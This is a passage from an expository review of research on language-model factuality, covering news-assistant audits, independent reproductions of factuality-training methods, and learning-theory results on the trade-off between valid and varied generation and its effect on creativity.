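The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses.

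Significant problems appeared in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing citations and citations that didn't support the claim. Accuracy problems affected 20%, and missing context 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, while the other three were all below 25%.

In one response about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical Radio France program as fact and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The assistants also did poorly on fast-changing stories. Excluding sourcing errors, 47% of responses about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

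The 20% figure for accuracy problems is closer to a rate of confabulation than the 45% figure, though it includes outdated information. The study's design may have raised the number of sourcing problems, since each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible and that broadcaster's journalists graded the result. A comparison limited to the BBC suggests improvement, with significant problems falling from 51% in its earlier study to 37%.

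The assistants have changed considerably since then, but comparable figures for 2026 are scarce. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cites the 2025 error rates, while reporting that 10% of people in a large survey now use chatbots for news. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that can get the facts right but fail on context and judgment, in ways that lend credibility to conspiracy theories. Checking only individual claims against sources would miss many of these failures. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a series of chatbot tests with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, whose title suggests that answers can also change from one day to the next.

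Readers can catch these errors only if they check the cited sources. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

### Questions with no source to find

Retrieval removes many of the errors models make when answering from memory. Most of the remaining errors are in search, reading and attribution, and their number depends heavily on the documents. When Hu and colleagues supplied profiles of the scientists in their questions, nearly all the errors disappeared. Court opinions and breaking news are harder to find and read correctly.

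But a search can't help if nobody has written the answer down. Menick and colleagues point out that a system that must quote its evidence is at a disadvantage on the Red Bull question, because its search results might not include a page saying that the drink doesn't make wings grow. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, since many articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%. Other true statements are hard to support with a short quotation, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would require evidence of every president's occupation.

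An obscure birthday may be missing from the web as well as from the training data. The model must still either guess or decline, but its input now contains pages about people with similar names. The news assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. A model that uses retrieval therefore still needs training in abstention, and it also has to learn that the documents it finds may not contain the answer.

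## Independent tests of factuality training

Most training results so far come from the method's designers, who also chose the model, the test questions and the checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent check of five methods. They rebuilt each method in its own paper's setup, then applied all five to one model and tested them with the same questions and judges. The five include FLAME, which limits factuality training to requests for facts, and the three-part reward by Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. Each of the other three, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH, uses a different measure of success.

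### FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, replaced preference pairs with simple labels. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 score passes a threshold. This score works like VeriScore's combined score with the target $K$ set to 100 claims. A sentence counts as good only if evidence supports every claim in it. Training makes good answers and sentences more likely and the others less likely.

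Such a high target favors long answers. The small model Gemma 2B raised its score from 61.7 to 86.5, but its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while its answers grew from 67 claims to 135. Doubling the claims alone, at the old precision, would have produced a score of about 87. These figures imply that unsupported claims rose from about 15 per answer to 28. Llama 3 8B did better because its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 while its supported claims rose from about 87 to 104.

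In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained small reasoning models with GRPO. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model can earn up to 1 more point for the share of facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports, and another for using the right format. Without these bonuses, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $3p - 1$ on average, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two-thirds.

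After this training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 57.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions wrongly, down from 78.0%. The drop came from refusals, which rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions. Checking facts in the model's reasoning, the method's main new idea, contributed little. Adding that check to a reward for format alone raised errors from 74.0% to 80.7%, whereas adding the points for correct answers and refusals lowered them to 60.7%.

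Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, put a description of the model's knowledge into the prompt. They sample six answers to each question and label the model's knowledge according to whether any answer is correct and whether the answers agree in meaning. One label, for example, means that the model has the knowledge but doesn't express it reliably. They train the model on short correct answers with these labels, and then with reinforcement learning. A separate model then corrects the trained model's answers using passages from Wikipedia.

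The main measure is precision on questions that the model appears to know. After factuality training, Llama 3 8B averaged 74.3% on the three question sets used in training, compared with 61.5% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On WebQuestions, which was not used in training, the gain was only 1.5 points. The baseline was also weak, since prompting the model with worked examples, without further training, reached 65.5% on the same three sets.

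The FAITH reward is a value between −2 and 2 that depends on the label, plus 1 if the answer is correct. The label describes the question, so as the formula stands, this value is the same whether the response is right, wrong or a refusal, and it gives the model no incentive to refuse.

### Published and reproduced results

Amatya and colleagues did not fully reproduce any of the five papers. In the table, a plus or minus sign marks a change in points.

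| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography score compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, answers preferred to those from standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, Gemma 2B retrained, F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactAlign, released Llama 3 8B model, F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| KnowRL, released model, share of attempted SimpleQA answers correct | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
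| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, precision on general factual requests | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH, precision gained in reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's advantage in accuracy held up, but it came mostly from avoiding the accuracy loss caused by ordinary preference training. In the new runs on the original 70-billion-parameter model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 53.9 on biographies. Adding ordinary preference training lowered the score to 51.6, while FLAME scored 54.2. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up, perhaps partly because Amatya and colleagues had to replace reward models that the original team never released and a judge model that OpenAI had retired.

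Their retraining of FactAlign left out the general preference data used in the original recipe. Huang and Chen had also found no gain without those data, and their model began to repeat itself. The released FactAlign model gave the best evidence in the study that training can remove errors. On 190 prompts, it made about as many claims per answer as the model it started from (45 compared with 46), but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4.

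An independent test reproduced KnowRL's published gain almost exactly, but the score leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 questions, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted still rose, from 2.0% (nine of 449) to 5.7% (two of 35).

Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL themselves and found that the outcome depended on the settings. With the KnowRL paper's learning rate and an initial supervised stage, refusals stayed at about 0.2% of training answers. Without that stage, or with the ten-times-higher learning rate in the released code, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. The two-thirds threshold predicts this collapse, because a model that gets few questions right earns the most reward by refusing all of them.

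### The same model and the same judges

For the direct comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model, and kept the rest of the model fixed. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones. The SimpleQA column gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The wrong-answer percentage is calculated from the other two.

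| Training | SimpleQA | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | General requests: supported claims | General requests: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 19.9 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 18.2 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 18.1 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 20.8 | 58.2% |
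| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 17.6 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.1 | 10.1% |

None of the gains in this table is statistically significant. The untrained model declined most SimpleQA questions, but two of the methods made it decline less often. FactGRPO more than tripled its wrong answers, and FAITH multiplied them by six. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH, while the other methods stayed within two points of the untrained model.

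Two significant gains appeared when a language model removed claims irrelevant to the prompt. FAITH's precision on biographies was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but its average biography was three words long, down from 274. The model had learned this brevity from the short answers in supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The other gain was in FactGRPO's combined score for biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This gain was no longer significant when the target number of claims changed from 20 to 23.

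FactGRPO also rewarded answers on the wrong subject. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. Both answers come from a first run that left out the relevance term. A second run included the term, but it added only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

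This shows that the reward allows padding, but not that the reward caused much padding here. The relevance filter removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. On general requests, it removed 4.0 and 4.4, respectively.

The choice between online reinforcement learning and fixed preference data made little difference. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. The training that followed shifted accuracy on short answers by less than one point and precision on long answers by less than three.

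### What Chen's larger run still supports

The test of FactGRPO was the least faithful to the original method. Chen and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters over about 3,700 steps on 40 GPUs. Amatya and colleagues trained an adapter for 400 steps, about a tenth as many, on two or three GPUs. Before the test, they predicted that the gain would fall far short of the published one. Their result is weak evidence of what the full training would do.

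But the shortened training doesn't explain the whole gap. Chen's supervised stage alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on general requests. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 examples and found almost no change on biographies (35.1% to 35.3%) or general requests (61.8% to 61.6%). Training with adapters or differences in testing may be responsible.

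The larger run is still good evidence that full-scale training can halve the number of claims that fail VeriScore's check without making answers less detailed. Chen and colleagues used different language models to check claims in training and in the final test, so the gain doesn't depend on the quirks of one checking model. As they acknowledge, training may still have fitted the model to VeriScore's procedure. Nobody has yet repeated the run at full scale.

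The other methods were also at a disadvantage in the shared test. FLAME is supposed to train a model on its own answers to factual requests, but here Llama 3.1 8B learned from answers written by Llama 2 70B. FAITH lacked its final correction stage. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on a single 8-billion-parameter model, and tested only in English. The study therefore shows that the methods' published gains are a poor guide to what a developer would get on a different model with a smaller budget, but not that the methods can't work.

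### How the choice of measurement changes the result

Several routine choices in scoring moved the results more than the training did. Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of each.

- Removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the methods that give long answers by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general requests.
- Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points. It also changed the ranking, moving FLAME and FactGRPO from below the untrained model to above it. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported.
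- Replacing GPT-4o with an open judge, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest.
- Changing the target number of claims from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's combined score for the same biographies from 0.442 to 0.331.

Even with every setting fixed, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. VeriScore can also count near-duplicates as separate claims, as when it credited one biography for both "a community leader" and "an community leader".

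Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's automatic labels. They agreed on whether the evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, their judgment matched VeriScore's for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore therefore tends to make models look less accurate than they are.

The untrained model made 27.6 claims per biography, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0. If the audit's rates held for all the claims, evidence would support about 17.1 of them, or 62% instead of 43%. An error this large could hide a real improvement, or make a false one appear, if it affected some methods more than others. The relevance filter was even less reliable. The researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the filter probably overestimates the amount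 of padding.

Training a better checker may not solve this. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes two models fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. They improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on tasks for AI agents.

### Gains on unfamiliar questions

Models trained to be factual have a similar problem. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models on preference pairs made only from biographies, then tested them on other kinds of request. Their DPO results below are FActScores for the first two tests and accuracy for the others.

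| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
| Open-ended factual requests | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |
| Short factual questions | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |

One false-premise question asks why Albert Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he actually won the 1921 prize. After factuality training, Llama 3 lost much of its ability to spot such mistakes, which had been good, while Llama 2 improved from a low starting point. The false-premise test had 986 questions, compared with only 44 people in the biography test, so Llama 3's loss is not a sampling accident.

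Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that training barely changed the model's behavior outside biographies. They compared the words Llama 2 favored before and after training and found about a third as many changes on open-ended requests as on biographies. This fits the small gains on those requests but can't explain a loss of 27 points, which requires a large change in behavior. They did not report the word comparison for the false-premise questions. Adding preference pairs about single facts brought Llama 3 back up to 67.3% on the false-premise questions and to 77.3% on the short factual ones.

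Later tests found better transfer but also some drawbacks. Huang and Chen trained Gemma 2B on 19 topics and tested it on those and 19 others. Compared with general preference data alone, the factuality data added 7.0 points on the training topics and 4.0 on the new ones.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests a method that trains a model on its own answers after removing the claims that a probe of its internal state marks as false. It reports gains that carried over between biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, although training on the same kind of text worked better. For Mistral 7B, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, while abstentions rose from 1.2% to 29.3%. Claims per biography fell from 63.1 to 10.5, which implies that supported claims fell from about 19 to 8. A control that kept claims at random reached 53.4%, so about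 half of the gain didn't depend on identifying false claims.

Abstention seems to transfer more easily. Ren and colleagues trained mainly with English sources, but their DeepSeek model's errors on Chinese questions still fell from 68.3% to 58.3%. Refusals rose by nearly as much, while correct answers rose by less than one percentage point. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) presents a method that trains a model to refuse by changing its internal activations. After training on one set of trivia questions, the model's hallucination rate on a different set fell from 50.7% to 11.7%, and it still correctly answered more than 95% of the questions it knew. A model may apply the same signal of uncertainty to many subjects, whereas recalling a fact about one person doesn't help it recall facts about another.

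### Where the errors went

The table sorts some of the clearest results by what happened to the errors. FactAlign appears twice because its effect depended on the model.

| Outcome | Training and test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Tian and colleagues' Wikipedia-scored pairs, Llama 2 biographies | False claims 5.2 → 2.0; true claims 12.2 → 17.1 |
| Removed | Released FactAlign model, tested by Amatya and colleagues | Unsupported claims 14.7 → 12.0; supported claims 30.5 → 32.4 |
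| Removed, perhaps with some padding | Main model of Chen and colleagues, rewarded for precision and relevance but not detail | Unsupported claims 22.1 → 10.8; supported claims 23.5 → 29.0 |
| Declined | TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions | Wrong 53.1% → 20.5%; abstained 14.8% → 48.5%; correct 32.1% → 31.0% |
| Declined | KnowRL by Ren and colleagues, SimpleQA | Wrong 78.0% → 57.7%; refused 20.3% → 40.7%; correct unchanged at 1.7% |
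| Shortened away | Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3 4B on general topics | False claims 2.3 → 0.4; true claims 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Shortened away | FAITH, biographies | Length 274 words → 3 |
| Padded over | FactAlign by Huang and Chen, Gemma 2B | Precision 77.4% → 79.6%; unsupported claims about 15 → 28 |
| Moved to another domain | Biography pairs of Yuan and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Biography score 86.4 → 91.9; false-premise accuracy 82.9% → 56.0% |

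## The formal trade-off between valid and varied output

Several of the training methods above cut errors mainly by making a model output less. At the extreme, a model that only outputs "I am a language model" never confabulates, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). Researchers in learning theory have studied how much of its range, if any, a generator has to give up to avoid errors.

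### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe generation as a game. A language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language, $K$, from a numbered and possibly infinite list of candidates. It then shows the strings in $K$ one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't shown. The generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid, meaning that they belong to $K$. It succeeds if, after some point, every output is valid.

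Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds on every such list. This was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that, even for simple lists, no algorithm can always identify the adversary's language from examples alone. A generator can succeed without identifying the language because it only has to produce strings that belong to it.

A generator can fail if it uses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples and moves on only when an example contradicts it. If a candidate listed before $K$ contains all of $K$ and other strings too, no example from $K$ will ever contradict it, so the generator can go on producing those invalid strings forever.

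Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method avoids this by favoring smaller languages. At step $t$, it takes the first $t$ candidates and discards those that conflict with the examples. A remaining candidate is critical if it is contained in every remaining candidate earlier on the list. The critical languages are therefore nested, and the method outputs an unseen string from the last one.

After a finite number of steps, $K$ becomes critical and remains critical. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of $K$ lacks some string of $K$, and the adversary must eventually show that string. From then on, the last critical language is either $K$ or a subset of it, so every output is valid. But the generator cannot determine when it has reached this point, so it keeps moving to smaller languages, and its output can shrink to a vanishing share of $K$.

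### An example with even and odd numbers

Suppose the strings are positive whole numbers. One candidate contains all of them. Each of the others contains every even number, plus the odd numbers up to some limit, which can be any odd number.

Every even number belongs to every candidate, so a generator that outputs only even numbers never makes an error. But if $K$ is the full set, the generator misses half of the language. Outputting any odd number larger than those the adversary has shown risks an error, because that number may be above the limit.

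If the full set comes first on the list and the limited sets follow in order of their limits, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method soon settles on the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to the largest one shown. If an adversary then shows the odd numbers in order, the method outputs only even numbers, even if there is no limit.

### Why validity and full breadth conflict

To define breadth formally, Kalavasis and colleagues consider everything that a generator could output if it stopped learning after $n$ examples. Let $S_n$ be those examples and $G(S_n)$ the set of possible outputs. The generator has both validity and full breadth if, after enough examples,

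$$G(S_n) = K \setminus S_n$$

This means that it could produce every valid string it hasn't seen, and nothing else.

They prove that this is impossible for any list on which Gold's task of naming the language is impossible, which includes most lists of interest. If a generator had both properties, the strings it can't output would be the invalid ones, and an algorithm could use this information to name the language. The proof covers generators for which a program can check whether a given string is a possible output, including those that write one token at a time. It also holds when the examples are random draws instead of an adversary's choices.

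Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently proved a similar result for one simple list, without restricting the type of generator. Their argument also works for the even and odd numbers. The adversary first shows 1, then even numbers. If this went on forever, the limit would be 1, so a valid generator must eventually rule out every odd number above 1. The adversary then shows 3 and more even numbers until the generator rules out every odd number above 3, then shows 5, and so on.

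If the generator never rules out the larger odd numbers at one of these stages, it fails for that stage's limit. Otherwise the adversary completes every stage and shows every whole number, so $K$ was the full set all along. But at the end of each stage, the generator had ruled out infinitely many valid numbers.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, then extended the impossibility to all generators and found exactly which lists allow full breadth. Each language $L$ on the list must have a finite "tell-tale" set of strings, and no smaller candidate inside $L$ may contain all of them. Dana Angluin had introduced this condition in 1980 for Gold's problem. The full set of whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers fits inside a candidate with a high enough limit, and that candidate is smaller than the full set.

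Demanding every valid string may be too strict, so the same paper also considers a weaker goal, in which a generator may miss any finite number of them. This is possible on some lists where full breadth is not. Suppose the candidates are all the whole numbers, or all of them except one. After seeing $n$ examples, a generator can output any unseen number above $n$. Its output is always valid once $n$ reaches the missing number, and it leaves out only finitely many valid numbers. But the weaker goal doesn't help with the even and odd numbers, where each limit excludes infinitely many odd numbers. It is also impossible for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages.

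The conflict requires an infinite list of candidates. If the limit could be at most 999, the generator could use the smallest candidate that fits its examples and switch to the full set as soon as it saw an odd number above 999. It would eventually achieve both validity and full breadth, although no fixed number of examples would guarantee this.

### What negative examples change

Now suppose the adversary shows every whole number and labels each one valid or invalid. If 7 is invalid, that rules out the full set and every limit of 7 or more, leaving only the limits 1, 3 and 5. The obvious strategy of taking the first candidate that fits now works on any list. A candidate that is too large contains an invalid string, and the generator will eventually see that string's label and reject the candidate. Once the generator has the right language, it can produce every string in that language.

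Gold had already shown that a learner can name the language from labeled examples. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that feedback after pretraining, which carries information about invalid outputs, could be crucial for reducing hallucinations while limiting mode collapse, the loss of breadth. Charikar and Pabbaraju study a version in which the generator can ask whether a string of its choice is valid, which they compare to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A later paper, *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), proves that unlimited such questions let a generator succeed on some collections where examples alone are not enough. Even a few questions can reduce the number of examples it needs. For a finite list of candidates, *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) shows that a generator with $f$ questions needs no more examples than would suffice for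 the hardest sublist with $f$ fewer candidates.

The feedback in factuality training is weaker than these labels. A preference pair only ranks two answers, each of which may mix true and false claims. Factuality labels can also be wrong, as Amatya and colleagues found when they audited VeriScore. Negative examples make full breadth possible, but a training method that uses them may still not reward it. The generator in the proof is designed to cover the whole language, whereas a model whose reward only penalizes errors can score just as well by saying very little.

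### How much a valid generator can cover

Full breadth is an all-or-nothing standard. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth as a share instead. They put the strings of $K$ in a fixed order $k_1, k_2, k_3, \dots$ and let $O$ be the set of everything the generator outputs over the whole game. The lower density of the output is

$$\liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \dots, k_N\}|}{N}$$

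The fraction is the share of the first $N$ valid strings that the generator ever produces. The limit is the lowest level that this share keeps returning to as $N$ grows.

No generator can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows $K$ from the start. The adversary can always show the earliest string that neither side has used, and so use at least half of the strings first. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that stays valid and guarantees a density of at least 1/8 on every list. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised this to 1/2.

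One of their examples, adapted here to use even numbers instead of multiples of 100, suggests how this can work. Whenever the adversary shows a new even number, the generator outputs the smallest unused even number. Whenever the adversary shows a new odd number, the generator outputs the smallest unused odd number, which may be an error. If the limit on odd numbers is 99, the adversary has only 50 to show, so the generator makes at most 50 errors. If there is no limit, the generator outputs at least half of the odd numbers and half of the even ones before the adversary shows them. A generator that sticks to even numbers could end up with only a quarter of the full set, because the adversary can show half of the even numbers first.

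Real training data contain only some of the valid strings. Kleinberg and Wei's second paper allows for this by letting the adversary show only part of $K$. If that part has density $\alpha$ in $K$, the generator can still guarantee output with density $\alpha/2$. For example, if $K$ is the whole numbers and the adversary shows only the even ones, the guarantee falls to a quarter.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because density is measured over all outputs in an endless game where new examples keep arriving. At any one moment, the generator may be working from a very narrow language. Kleinberg and Wei also studied generators that must name a candidate language at every step and eventually name only languages inside $K$. Such a generator can name $K$ itself infinitely often, but for some lists of examples it must also keep returning to languages whose density in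 $K$ is close to zero. A released chat model is more like a generator stopped at one moment than one that learns forever, so a guarantee about total output over time gives limited assurance that the model's output will be varied.

### Permitted errors and local gaps

Chat models never stop making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, therefore let a generator err forever, as long as the long-run share of steps with errors doesn't exceed a set rate. Even a rate of zero allows infinitely many errors, for example at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They prove that allowing errors in this way makes generation possible for some collections where it otherwise isn't.

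These collections are too large to arrange in a numbered list, since any collection that can be numbered allows generation with finitely many errors and a density of 1/2. Arbitrary facts can produce a collection this large. One example is the collection of all possible endless registers of people whose birthdays follow no rule. There are too many possible registers to number, and, as in pretraining, the entries seen so far don't help predict the next one.

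There is no general rule for how much breadth a generator gains by tolerating more errors. For any density up to 1/2 and any error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection that requires at least that error rate and allows at most that density, however many further errors the generator makes. They also point out that a generator can keep its error rate low by repeating valid strings, even if many of its distinct outputs are wrong, so they prove results for generators that are not allowed to repeat themselves as well.

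A generator can also have high density and still leave large gaps. Suppose it skips 10 numbers after 1,000, 20 after a million, 30 after a billion, and so on. The gaps grow without limit but make up a negligible share of the whole, so the density doesn't change. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) uses a stricter measure, which requires good coverage within every sufficiently large region. In this example, that measure is zero. In text, such a gap might be a neglected topic or style.

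When the strings lie along a line, the best possible local coverage can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list and on $K$. A single generator can achieve the best value for every possible $K$. In two or more dimensions, as with the vectors language models use to represent text, there may be no such generator. A generator with the best coverage for one language may have to do worse if $K$ turns out to be another, so its designer must choose which languages to favor.

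### From the theorems to chat models

The impossibility results concern the worst case. They show that every generator fails for some language on the list, but that language may not be one anyone uses. The positive results are just as far from practice, since the generator's errors stop after a finite number of examples, but that number has no upper bound. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with random examples the chance of an invalid generator can fall exponentially, at a rate that depends on an unknown distribution. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that this literature largely ignores limits on computation, and proves that limiting memory creates further trade-offs with breadth.

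The definitions also fit language models awkwardly. A typical model gives every string some probability, however tiny, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. Such a model always has full breadth and is never valid under Kalavasis and colleagues' definition, but users care about how probable the outputs are. A model that tells the same story 99% of the time will seem narrow even if it could tell any other.

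Breadth in this sense doesn't require originality either. The generator that outputs the smallest unused number reaches the best possible density without doing anything surprising. A thousand stories that differ only in the hero's name count as a thousand strings. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) treats validity and novelty as separate requirements, but novelty there only means not repeating a string. Density also depends on the order of the strings. Even numbers make up half of the whole numbers in the usual order, but Kleinberg and Wei describe an order in which odd numbers become ever rarer, so the density of the even numbers rises to 1. To measure density for text, someone would have to decide which strings matter most.

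### Facts and stories in one model

A chat model receives both factual questions and requests for stories. We can treat each string as a prompt with its answer. Suppose every candidate language accepts any coherent story when the prompt asks for one, and accepts "I don't know" in answer to any factual question. The candidates then differ only in which factual claims they accept.

In this setting, stories are like the even numbers because they are valid whichever candidate is correct. A model that abstained on doubtful facts would lose some true claims that it couldn't distinguish from false ones, but it could still write every possible story. The theorems therefore don't show that a model must write a narrower range of stories to be more accurate about facts.

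The argument is weaker when the boundary between fact and fiction is unclear. A historical novel may invent a conversation but perhaps not the outcome of a war, and a speech written for a real politician can invent phrases but not a voting record. The model has to learn from examples how much invention is acceptable, so avoiding every possible error could make its writing less varied.

The theorems also describe what some generator could do, not what a particular training method will produce. They don't rule out that training a model to be cautious about birthdays could also make it more cautious when writing stories, since both depend on the same parameters.

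## Measured effects on creative writing and idea generation

Testing whether caution about facts carries over to stories requires a way to measure creativity. Since J. P. Guilford's work in 1950, psychologists have distinguished two parts of creativity. Divergent thinking means producing many different and unusual ideas, such as new uses for a brick. Convergent thinking means finding an answer that works within the limits of the task. Fine-tuning could make a model worse at one without affecting the other.

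### How researchers measure creativity

Divergent-thinking tests, such as listing uses for a brick, measure how many ideas a model produces and how unusual they are. They are quick to score, but they don't require plot, characters or style, and an idea can be unusual because it is useless.

A program can estimate how surprising a story is by turning each sentence into a vector and measuring the distance between neighboring vectors. An unexpected twist scores highly, but so does an unrelated sentence, such as one copied from a cookbook.

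Language models can judge whole stories cheaply, but they seem least reliable on matters of taste. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Model judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer, even if its overall quality was similar to that of other answers. Expert readers can assess craft and originality, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree too. Someone who reads one good story also can't tell that the model gives nearly the same story to everyone else.

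Detecting a loss of diversity requires many answers to the same prompt. A program can count how many words and phrases are distinct, or it can compare meanings by measuring the similarity of vectors that represent whole texts. The two methods can give opposite results. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories written by Olmo 3 before and after its training as a reasoning model. A score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

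More varied output is also not necessarily better. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that told a wider range of jokes than before but left out the punchlines. One joke consisted only of the question "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" The model also cut off about a third of its stories early.

### Three ways of reducing confabulation

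In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested how three existing methods affect both kinds of creativity. They expected the methods to make models less creative.

- In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and then writes a final version.
- Contrasting layers, or DoLa, changes how the model picks each token. It compares the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's and favors tokens that gained probability in between.
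- Retrieval added the three best-matching passages from a collection of programming guides and code to the prompt.

The first test, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems and bans up to five techniques per problem. Its divergent score is the average share of techniques in a model's program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. A program with four techniques, one of them new, scores 0.25. The convergent score is the share of programs that work and avoid the banned techniques.

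The second test, CS4, has 50 story instructions, each with 7 to 39 constraints. GPT-4 writes a first version, and the model being tested revises it to meet the constraints. The divergent score multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct. The convergent score multiplies coherence by the share of constraints met, both as judged by GPT-5-mini.

The table shows percentage changes in the divergent scores relative to the same model without the method. A 5% gain would raise a score from 0.20 to 0.21.

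| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | Llama 1B up to +12.5%; Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B +2 to +4%; Mistral 7B −3 to +2% | Llama 1B and 8B +5 to +8%; Mistral 7B about +2% |
| Contrasting layers | Llama 1B −2.5 to −1%; Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen-Coder 7B −1 to −0.5%; Mistral 7B mostly negative, from −2.5 to +3% | Llama 1B down to about −8%; Llama 8B and Mistral 7B −3 to −2% |
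| Retrieval | Llama 70B up to +3%; Llama 8B down to −5%; the others within 3% either way | Not tested |

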